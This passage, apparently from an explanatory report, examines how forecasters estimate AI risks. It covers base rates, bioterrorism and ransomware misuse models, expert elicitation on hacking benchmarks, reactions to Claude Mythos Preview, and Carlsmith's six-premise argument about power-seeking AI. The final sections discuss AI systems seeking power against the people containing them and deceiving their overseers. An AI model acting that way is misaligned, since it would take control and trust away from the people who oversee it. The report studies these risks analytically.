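| Industrial accidents | Frequent small harms, rare large ones, and safer designs afterwards | People can learn only from accidents they survive |
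| Weapons | Deliberate development of dangerous systems, with long periods of restraint | Weapons don't pursue goals, and the restraint may owe something to luck |
| Past predictions of doom | Nearly all alarms are false | Nobody could look back on a correct prediction of extinction |

The sceptics' most intuitive comparison may be with past predictions of human extinction, all of which have failed. This comparison is weakened by the fact that no one would be alive to count the predictions if one had come true. The record is more informative about smaller catastrophes, because people survive to report them. Even then, some warnings prove false partly because people act on them, as programmers did when they spent years repairing software before 2000.

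Experts can disagree about familiar risks too. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, notes that experts have reached vastly different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents, even when using similar models.

Some concerned participants thought that AI would change the world too radically for base rates to be much help. But a forecaster who gives up base rates has to rely more on theoretical argument, which the sceptics distrust. One participant argued more modestly that nobody should start out extremely confident, because different reference classes point to different priors. This seems right, and it counts against estimates very close to either 0% or 100%.

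### Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so the observed frequency is zero. A short record without an event doesn't show that the event is impossible, and statisticians have several ways to turn such a record into a probability. Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, assumes that the event has the same unknown probability every year, and that every possible value of that probability is equally plausible at the start. After n years with s events, the probability of an event in the next year is

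(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The effect is the same as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an event and one without. Electronic computers have existed for about 80 years, so a forecaster who starts the record there gets 1/82, or about 1.2%. The Jeffreys prior, named after Harold Jeffreys, gives more initial weight to probabilities near zero and one. It adds half an event and half a year without one:

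(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

For the same 80 years, the result is 0.5/81, or about 0.6%. If the forecaster instead uses the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed, both methods give a few in a million.

| Record without an event | Method | Chance next year | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 years | Laplace | 1.2% | 48% |
| 80 years | Jeffreys | 0.6% | 28% |
| 300,000 years | Laplace | 0.0003% | 0.025% |
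| 300,000 years | Jeffreys | 0.0002% | 0.012% |

Using a different record changes the estimated chance by 2100 by a factor of about 2,000, compared with a factor of about two for using a different method. The two groups' 2023 medians, 0.12% and 20%, lie between the lowest and highest of these estimates.

A concerned forecaster could argue that neither record is relevant, because AI capable of causing a catastrophe doesn't exist yet. With no years on the record, both formulas give 50%, which reflects only their starting assumptions. Laplace's rule also gives the same 1.2% chance to any event that hasn't happened in 80 years. If someone lists 50 independent catastrophes of this kind, the rule implies a 46% chance that at least one happens next year, which is absurd. The rule suits someone who knows only how often an event has happened, and everyone knows more than that about both AI and extinction.

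The longer record of human survival is better evidence about natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) assumes a constant extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). If the risk of natural extinction were 1 in 14,000 a year, humans would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given them a one-in-ten chance, so the true risk is probably below that too. If the record begins with a roughly 315,000-year-old fossil from Morocco, the limit based on a one-in-a-million chance of survival falls from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 22,800.

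One objection is that anyone who studies humanity's past must belong to a species that has survived so far, even if most such species go extinct early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a condition to their model: humans have to develop the ability to do science before they go extinct. If extinction rates were high, the few species that reached that stage would usually have reached it early, so humanity's long history is still evidence against high rates. In the simplest version of the model, the condition raised the upper limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tended to develop.

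The objection holds if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop. Everyone able to ask the question would then look back on a long history of survival, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed timescale implausible because chance plays a part in nearly all biological and cultural change.

They also stress that their limits don't apply to dangers our ancestors never faced. Humans have lived with computers for less than a thousandth of their history, so their long survival is very little evidence about AI, though it is good evidence that an asteroid won't kill everyone this century.

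### Building a baseline for bioterrorism

Forecasters can do better when related events have happened. Righetti estimated the annual chance that a "lone wolf" causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Lone wolves here are individuals or groups of up to five not directed by a state or terrorist organisation. None has ever caused such an epidemic, but researchers have recorded people's attempts to obtain biological weapons.

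Righetti starts with the number of people who have the relevant education and enough money. Righetti multiplies this by the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and then by the share of those who could also handle practical problems, such as avoiding the police. The last two factors are the share who would try in a given year and the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. The calculation treats biology PhDs, people with bachelor's degrees in science and technology, and everyone else separately. It gives an annual risk of 0.15%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%.

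This structure separates attempts from successes. An attempt means at least a month of serious effort, so an online threat doesn't count. To estimate how often people try, Righetti took 13 cases from 1993 to 2024 in which people pursued biological agents other than toxins. At least half of the perpetrators whose education is known had a degree. With about 21 million people in the relevant group over 30 years, this implies roughly one attempt a year for every 100 million people. But few of the perpetrators were trying to start an epidemic. Rose Hadshar, who compiled a separate set of cases for the project, judged which perpetrators would have sought a pandemic agent if they could have made one. Hadshar's total of about 2.5 cases since 1970 implies an annual rate of about 1 in 450 million people.

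The same database contains 581 attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded. Among individuals who sought biological agents, 10 out of 48 (21%) succeeded. Righetti adjusted the success rate upward, reasoning that people who can already make a virus are probably more competent than the average plotter.

Estimating the base rate requires judgement at almost every step, starting with how many incidents went unrecorded. The public record contains about eight cases involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some experts told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions was above 10 a year, more than 30 times as many. Righetti also compared epidemic terrorism with plots against American presidents, mass shootings and serial killings, and had to judge how much rarer it was than each. The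 estimate that 20% of attacks would become epidemics relies heavily on private conversations with experts.

The report even gives two different estimates of how many people would try. The main calculation uses 0.03 attempts a year per million people with a bachelor's degree in science or technology. An appendix gives the chance for a given person as about 1 in a billion, which is 30 times lower.

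Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a median baseline of 0.1% a year. That is close to Righetti's figure, but they had already read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have influenced them. In a larger survey whose participants hadn't seen the draft, baseline forecasts for a human-caused outbreak differed by a factor of about 200. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and the wording of a question can change the answers considerably.

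### Why a new test score leaves the baseline in dispute

Righetti also estimated how much AI could add to the risk. Suppose a trial showed that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science and technology degrees to make a virus, and a second test showed that it could help them plan an attack. Without new safeguards, the estimated annual risk would rise sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%.

Another forecaster might accept that sevenfold increase but start from a baseline of 0.0015%, which would raise their estimate to 0.0105%. The two forecasts would still differ by a factor of 100, as they did before the trial, because both baselines were multiplied by the same number. The gap in percentage points would grow from about 0.15 to 1.04. A trial of how much AI helps volunteers can't resolve the disagreement about baselines, because it doesn't measure how many people want to start an epidemic.

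The ratio between the forecasts can also grow if the forecasters disagree about how many attempts fail. Suppose both expect two successful attacks in some period, but one expects 10 attempts and the other expects 100, most of which the authorities never notice. If AI adds 10 percentage points to the success rate of every attempt, the first forecaster now expects 3 successes and the second expects 12. Their forecasts differ by a factor of four, even though they agreed on the test result and on the original number of successful attacks. Failed attempts missing from the public record therefore matter even if none came close to succeeding.

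Waiting for attacks would be a very slow way to settle the dispute. The probability of a century without an attack would be about 35% if the annual risk were 1.05%, and about 99% if it were 0.0105%. Such a century would therefore favour the lower figure by a likelihood ratio of only about 3. Better records of attempts could help sooner, and Righetti suggests that government agencies may have private information that would narrow the range.

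## How a test score is turned into a risk of misuse

The standard way to get from a test score to a risk of misuse is to multiply four terms: attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage per success. The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack usually takes several steps and fails if any of them fails:

probability of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance that an attacker who has completed the earlier steps will complete the next one. A strong score on a hacking benchmark might raise one or more of these probabilities. It might also change how many people attack, or how often. Experts who accept the score can disagree about each of these effects.

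### A worked example from ransomware

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the model to nine kinds of cyberattack. SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risk, led the work. In one scenario, criminals break into a small or medium-sized business, copy and encrypt its data, and demand a ransom. The baseline assumes that AI gives no useful help and that 10 skilled groups each make 200 attacks a year. About 6.4% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim roughly $0.8 million, so the expected damage is about $102 million a year.

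The 6.4% chance of success comes from multiplying the chances of success at each step of an attack. The attackers have a 60% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of running their own code, a 70% chance of gaining wider permissions and a 65% chance of reaching other machines. Those four steps alone reduce the chance of success to about 14%, and the remaining, easier steps bring it down to 6.4%. Even if AI made every step certain, the chance of success would rise by a factor of about 16, while the numbers of groups and attempts have no such limit.

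Even the baseline damage is uncertain. Murray and colleagues assumed that 30% of victims pay, although in one industry survey 56% had paid and recovered their data. Security companies' figures for the average payment across all sizes of business ranged from about $0.55 million to $3.9 million, and one company found that the average had halved in a year. As a check, the team calculated that if all ransomware criminals earned what the model implies, global ransom payments would be about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million reported for 2024. This makes the baseline plausible, but it can't show whether the individual terms are right, because errors in them could offset each other.

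### SaferAI's six steps

The companion paper by Murray and colleagues sets out the general method. Researchers first choose a manageable set of scenarios, each defined by an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The nine cyber scenarios range from amateurs redirecting a company's invoices to a leading state's best hackers stealing weapons designs. Second, they break each scenario into the four terms and the chain of attack steps. Third, they use historical records and expert review to estimate what every term would be without AI. To test the review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three.

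In the fourth step, researchers choose test results that might be relevant to each term. The cyber study used the benchmarks Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles written for competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each term would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty. In the sixth step, a Monte Carlo simulation combines these estimates by repeatedly drawing a value for each term from the experts' ranges and multiplying the values together. The result is a range of possible annual damage.

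The risk estimate depends most on the fifth step, because no data link a benchmark score to, say, the number of ransomware groups. Sometimes the benchmark is barely relevant. Neither of the two benchmarks tests anything like ransom negotiation, so Murray and colleagues used Cybench for that term, partly because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well attackers could encrypt a victim's files. Several experts found it hard to generalise from the puzzles to negotiation. Some argued that a model good at code used to be good at most things, but that newer training methods can produce a model that is excellent at programming and no better at persuasion.

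For this step SaferAI uses *structured expert elicitation*, a fixed procedure for collecting, discussing and combining experts' probabilities. It follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the question alone and gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Asking for the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then see one another's answers and reasons and discuss them. SaferAI has superforecasters lead the discussion. Each expert then privately gives new estimates, which the researchers combine mathematically.

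The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make people examine their reasoning, not to produce a consensus. A wide spread in the second round is therefore a legitimate result, and the researchers can use it to see which terms need better evidence.

The procedure is slow. For the ransomware scenario alone, each expert had to make 50 judgements, covering ten terms at five levels of AI capability, and the work took weeks. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated the effect of AI in that scenario only. For all nine scenarios, the team also asked a language model to play five invented experts, and had one human expert check its answers for implausible values.

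### What the experts and the simulated experts found

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available in late 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The estimates rose again for a system that could solve every task in both benchmarks. None of the four terms accounted for most of the increase across scenarios. In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware aimed at large companies, current AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which reduced the averages, so the method may explain part of the apparent fall.

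All nine results rest on the simulated experts' estimates, and the ransomware scenario suggests that the results may be too low. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were as much as 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

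The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. As the benchmark tasks became harder, the spread of their estimates widened for quantities but stayed about the same for probabilities. Part of the explanation is that a probability can't exceed 100%. The quantities, which have no upper limit, can create the largest differences between two experts' totals.

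Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average, but others didn't. Wider ranges might be expected in those cases, for the reasons philosophers give for taking peers' dissent seriously. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance from the group average ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One participant apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value three times lower than it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

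Much of the experts' discussion was about criminals and their victims, and a more accurate benchmark score would not have settled their disagreements. Some thought AI would bring in many new attackers by supplying the technical skill they lack. Others said the main obstacle to joining the ransomware business is getting accepted by an established gang, one of which used to demand a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about how many attacks each gang would attempt. AI could automate the most time-consuming work, but a gang that attacks much more often is also more likely to attract the police. As for damage, several experts doubted that better AI would raise ransoms by much, because gangs already base their demands on what a company can afford.

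### One set of scores, two interpretations

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot that makes the disagreement easier to see because it covered a single step. In the scenario, a criminal group has already tricked its way into a large American company. Experts estimated the probability that the group then succeeds in creating and deploying malware. They were all given the same baseline of 25% without AI, which came from professional forecasters in a separate study.

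The researchers picked five Cybench tasks relevant to attackers and ordered them by how long the fastest human team had needed, from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had to assume it was the hardest one an AI system could solve and that the criminals had full access to the system. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and give a first estimate, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise.

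Of twenty people invited, eleven accepted. Two of them couldn't attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating, so the appendix has seven experts' answers for the two easiest tasks and five for the rest. The organisers split the experts into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. Their second-round estimates were as follows.

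| Fastest human time on the hardest task the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

Murray and colleagues summarise the results as 30% to 35% for AI systems of the time and 40% to 65% for systems that saturate the benchmark. The second range does not show that nobody gave a final answer between 38% and 70% for the hardest task.

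Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so an AI system able to solve such difficult problems would help them greatly. Its members thought the hardest tasks were beginning to resemble real malware development. Group B replied, in effect, that a competition puzzle is a single problem with clear boundaries, whereas a real attack involves many connected problems at once. Its members also thought that few criminals would know how to get the best out of an AI system. One member wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on a task's difficulty and more on whether it resembled a real network.

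Both groups accepted that the AI could solve the task. They disagreed about the size of the inference gap, or how much one can infer about an attack from the AI's success on the task. In Bayesian terms, this is a disagreement about how strong the evidence is.

The discussions may have widened the split. For the four-hour task, group A's estimates narrowed from a range of 40% to 60% to a range of 55% to 60%. Its average rose from 52% to 58% while group B's barely changed, so the gap between the groups grew from 18 percentage points to 25. With three people in group A and two in group B, this could easily be chance. However, the 70%, 70% and 75% in the last row aren't three independent judgements, because by then the members of group A had spent the workshop listening to each other.

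The pilot has other weaknesses. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The question also left out details, and experts asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. Human solving time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since some tasks are slow mainly because they are tedious. Two members of group A gave lower estimates for the two-hour task than for the 42-minute one, and one explained that the longer task needed less creativity.

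Even so, hurried answers probably don't explain the basic disagreement. The nine experts in the later ransomware study had weeks rather than minutes, and they too argued about whether benchmark tasks carry over to real attacks. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of the same kind won't help, and they recommend uplift trials and combinations of tests with different weaknesses. But nobody can run a realistic uplift trial on a leading state's hackers, and a trial can't measure an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

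### How far one step can move the total

If AI raises the probability of the malware step from 25% to 40% and nothing else changes, the expected harm rises by a factor of 1.6. If it raises the probability to 65%, the factor is 2.6. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, this step alone can't raise the factor above 4, however the score is interpreted. The two groups' averages for the hardest task, 72% and 38%, correspond to factors of 2.9 and 1.5. The final risk estimates would therefore differ by a factor of less than two, although the averages looked far apart in the workshop.

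The assumption that nothing else changes matters much more. The following figures are invented, but a reasonable expert could make each assumption in the table.

| What else changes | Step rises to 40% | Step rises to 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Defenders halve the attackers' chance at another step | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Twice as many attackers, each making three times as many attempts | 9.6 | 15.6 |
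| The same, and each success does 50% more damage | 14.4 | 23.4 |

The answer changes by a factor of about 1.6 from the left column to the right, and by a factor of 18 from the second row to the last. Two experts who agree completely about the malware step could still disagree about whether AI will make this kind of crime slightly rarer or fourteen times more costly.

The largest omission from SaferAI's estimates is how defenders respond to AI. Murray and colleagues left this out because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, though they say the models could include it. In the ransomware scenario, software updates that cut the attackers' chance of getting in from 60% to 30% would halve the expected damage. A sceptic who expects companies to make such updates would see the published increases as upper limits, but someone who doubts that small businesses will ever update their software promptly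 would not.

The terms also affect one another. If attacks succeed more often, they become more profitable, which may attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture this link. The method also deals poorly with rare disasters. Suppose that one successful ransomware attack in a thousand did $1 billion of damage instead of $0.8 million. The average damage per success would rise to about $1.8 million, and the total would more than double, even though the other 999 attacks did no more damage than before.

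The limit of 4 also depends on the 25% baseline. If an attacker has a 1% chance at some step and AI raises it to 50%, the expected harm rises fiftyfold. If amateurs never attempt a kind of attack, the baseline is zero and no multiplier can be calculated. Murray and colleagues note that their approach is hard to apply to attacks that nobody carries out today, which are the ones many people concerned about AI have in mind. These people care most about whether a new capability makes possible an attack that used to be out of reach.

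### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, citing its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that the model essentially saturates Cybench. The condition in the pilot's last question was therefore met within about a year. But this didn't show whether group A or group B was right, because nobody has measured how often criminals with such a system succeed.

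Reactions to the announcement differed about as widely as the groups had. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* describes opinions ranging from the view that damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars to the view that small, freely available models could do similar things with the right setup. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* called on policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. A sceptic quoted by Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, accepted some of the results but asked under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the chance at 50/50.

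Some of the disagreement was about capabilities, and better measurement helped. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and had caused no catastrophe. But some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. Newer tests showed a clear difference between the two models.

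The index mostly measures exploit development, the ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. Finding unknown flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's practical advantage in it was unclear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for this work, so the rise could be due to people searching harder. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that earlier AI tools had already examined. Curl's maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding problems than the older tools.

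The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model had improved significantly on simulated multi-step attacks. This answers part of group B's objection, because such simulations are much closer to a real attack than separate puzzles. But the institute couldn't determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Quinn, a technology journalist. Experts who accept the result can therefore expect anything from little extra harm to a great deal, depending on how well defended they think most valuable targets are.

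The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought that the model was roughly on trend after accounting for its larger size, but that AI hacking had still reached a frightening level. Both can be true, because steady progress on a benchmark can suddenly change the risk if it crosses a threshold that makes a previously hopeless step feasible. A forecaster who looks only at the trend line would miss that change.

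### What the harm data can settle

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the number of security flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than double the 2025 total. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%.

Sceptics can cite the steady share of flaws that are exploited as a sign that attackers aren't getting better at using what AI finds, and can add that owners can fix the flaws they discover first. Concerned experts can point out that 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is about 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. Neither the share nor the number of exploited flaws measures harm, because attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

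In the same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said their methods were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks it had seen.

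In the misuse model, this looks more like a rise in the number of actors and attempts than in the probability of success against a well-defended target. A hacking benchmark is least useful for predicting the number of actors and attempts, and SaferAI's experts disagreed most about these terms. The rise is evidence against the view that criminals would be slow to adopt AI. It also gives some support to the view that ordinary defences would keep working, provided that people use them.

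A sharper test would need a prediction made in advance. Murray and colleagues predict that once AI systems saturate BountyBench, each skilled ransomware group will make substantially more attacks, enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. They also plan to register predictions before uplift trials begin. Attributing a change in crime to AI will still be difficult, because AI systems and criminals' behaviour are both changing quickly, and ransom payments can double or halve in a year for other reasons. That variation could hide a 1.6-fold increase in harm, the pilot's lower estimate, but not a fourteenfold increase.

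## How a capable system is thought to lead to loss of control

Many concerned experts worry less about people using AI to do harm than about AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended and that people can no longer stop. Forecasters have no records of past cases of this, so they break the danger into a chain of premises and estimate how likely each one is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) did this in unusual detail, and a dozen reviewers then gave their own estimates for much the same chain.

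### Six premises

The argument starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI system that makes plans and understands its situation therefore has a reason to gain resources and influence. Carlsmith argues that a power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

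The systems in question have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. A benchmark score is mostly evidence about the first property.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate | Main reason it might be false |
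|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialised tools may do the same work |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most power-seeking |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures may come first and prompt people to act |
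| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | People may regain control even after a disaster |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The AI systems may create a good future anyway |

Each estimate assumes that the earlier premises are true. In the third premise, a system is "safe" if it doesn't seek power in the situations it actually meets, even if it might in others. Carlsmith found this premise especially hard to judge. Making a system safe in every possible situation seemed very difficult to him, but he thought companies might make it safe in the situations it meets by limiting what it can do and watching it closely.

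Multiplying the six estimates gives about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to civilisation. Such a catastrophe needn't kill anyone, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 2023 estimates for extinction or collapse. Carlsmith's original estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and the total ranged from about 1% with low values for every premise to about 40% with high ones. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new values for the six premises.

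### What the reviewers answered

The public reviews include ten people who answered at least five of the premises separately. Most are philosophers or AI researchers.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
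| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

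The other two don't fit the table because they didn't give a separate probability for every premise. Nate Soares merged several premises and gave a total of more than 77%, while an anonymous academic computer scientist skipped the third premise and gave less than 0.001%. These were the highest and lowest totals, although everyone had read the same report.

Multiplying the answers in each row gives a figure close to the stated total, except for Kokotajlo, whose answers multiply to 44%, well below the stated 65%. Kokotajlo was one of the reviewers who thought a long list of premises biases the result downward.

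Two of the reviewers put the risk at about 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace expected the systems to take much longer to build, and suspected that anyone who learned how to build them would also learn how to shape their goals. The software engineer thought the systems were very likely to be built and hard to make safe, but expected early warnings to prevent serious damage.

### Finding the steps that divide two people

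When two people multiply the same chain of probabilities, the ratio between their totals is the product of the ratios at each step. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(A/B) = log(a₁/b₁) + log(a₂/b₂) + … + log(a₆/b₆)

A and B are the two totals, and a₁ and b₁ are the two people's answers to the first premise. Dividing each term by the sum gives that premise's share of the disagreement. The following example uses two invented experts.

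| Step | A | B | A ÷ B | Share of the log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capability | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 2% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 5% |
| 3. Difficulty of making systems safe | 60% | 10% | 6 | 33% |
| 4. Serious damage | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 17% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 60% | 10% | 6 | 33% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 11% |
| Total | 11.7% | 0.048% | 243 | 100% |

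If a test proved that the systems in the first premise exist, both experts would move to 100% on that step. The ratio between their totals would fall from 243 to 216, but the gap between them would widen from about 11.6 to 12.9 percentage points. If they instead agreed about either the third or the fifth step, the ratio would fall to about 40.

The same method works for a group if we take the logarithm of each person's total and calculate how much of the variance comes from each premise. For the nine reviewers who answered all six, the third and fifth premises together account for about 84% of the variance and the first for less than 1%. But Thorstad's answers of 0.1% and 0.5% largely produce that result. Without Thorstad, the third and fifth premises account for about 25% each, the first for 20%, the fourth for 17%, the sixth for 11% and the second for 2%.

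Most of the spread comes from disagreement about how hard it would be to make the systems safe and whether people could recover from failures, but capability still matters for some pairs of volunteers. Kokotajlo's combined probability for the first five premises is 26 times Wallace's, and the first premise alone contributes a factor of 7.7. If both assumed that the systems exist and changed nothing else, the ratio would fall to about 3.4. We can't tell from eight or nine volunteers how common each kind of disagreement is among experts generally.

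### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a company that organises superforecasters, later asked some of them to estimate probabilities for the same six premises. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and gave final answers in May 2023. Their medians were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%.

The superforecasters' first three medians are all higher than Carlsmith's estimates. They multiply to 42%, against Carlsmith's 21%, so the superforecasters thought it twice as likely that dangerous systems would be feasible, tempting and hard to make safe. But their last three medians multiply to 0.5%, against Carlsmith's 25%. They expected people to prevent most serious damage, and to stop almost all of the remaining cases from ending in a permanent loss of power. They also doubted that such a loss would necessarily be a catastrophe, which is partly an ethical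 question that can't be answered by measuring capability.

Multiplying the probabilities of all six steps gives Carlsmith an estimate about 25 times the superforecasters'. If the systems were proven to exist, the ratio would rise to about 30, because the superforecasters already thought them more likely than Carlsmith did, so their estimate would rise by a smaller factor.

The superforecasters' median for the overall probability was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. Group medians can mismatch like this even when every forecaster is consistent. The wording of the questions also mattered. The same project asked about AGI by 2070 and got a median of 40%, half the probability that the superforecasters gave to Carlsmith's systems. The two definitions differ, but perhaps not by enough to explain such a large gap.

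### Where the method can mislead

The step-by-step comparison assumes that a capability result changes only the capability step, but it may change the later ones too. A forecaster who estimates the third step in 2021 has to average over systems that arrive in 2030 and in 2069. If they arrive early, researchers will have had less time to learn how to control them. A result that points to early arrival might therefore lead Expert A to raise the third step from 60% to 70%, which would increase the ratio with B from 216 to 252.

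The same tests could also bring A and B closer. If they showed the systems deceiving their overseers, B might raise the estimate for the third step from 10% to 30%, and the ratio would fall to 72 if A's answer stayed the same. The method identifies the steps on which two people disagree today, but they still have to say in advance which results would change their estimates for those steps.

Multiplying the probabilities also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, so Carlsmith accepts that the product is a lower bound. For example, people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity without strong incentives, or might deploy an unsafe system that never looked attractive. Carlsmith would have added only a percentage point or two for these cases. Lifland estimated a 30% chance of catastrophe by Carlsmith's route and a 35% to 40% chance of any existential catastrophe involving AI.

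Other routes to catastrophe make the largest proportional difference to low estimates. Suppose A and B both add a 1% chance of catastrophe by some route outside the six premises if the main route does not occur. A's total rises from 11.7% to 12.5%, while B's rises from 0.048% to about 1.05%. The ratio between them falls from 243 to 12, although neither has changed any answer in the original chain. Anyone who reaches a very low estimate by multiplication therefore needs to be confident that the list of routes is nearly complete.

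The number of premises can also distort the estimate. Someone reluctant to assign any premise more than 90% gets at most 53% from six premises and 35% from ten. People may also treat the premises as more independent than they are, because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have come true. Soares, like some of the concerned participants in 2023, thought the argument should instead list the steps needed for survival.

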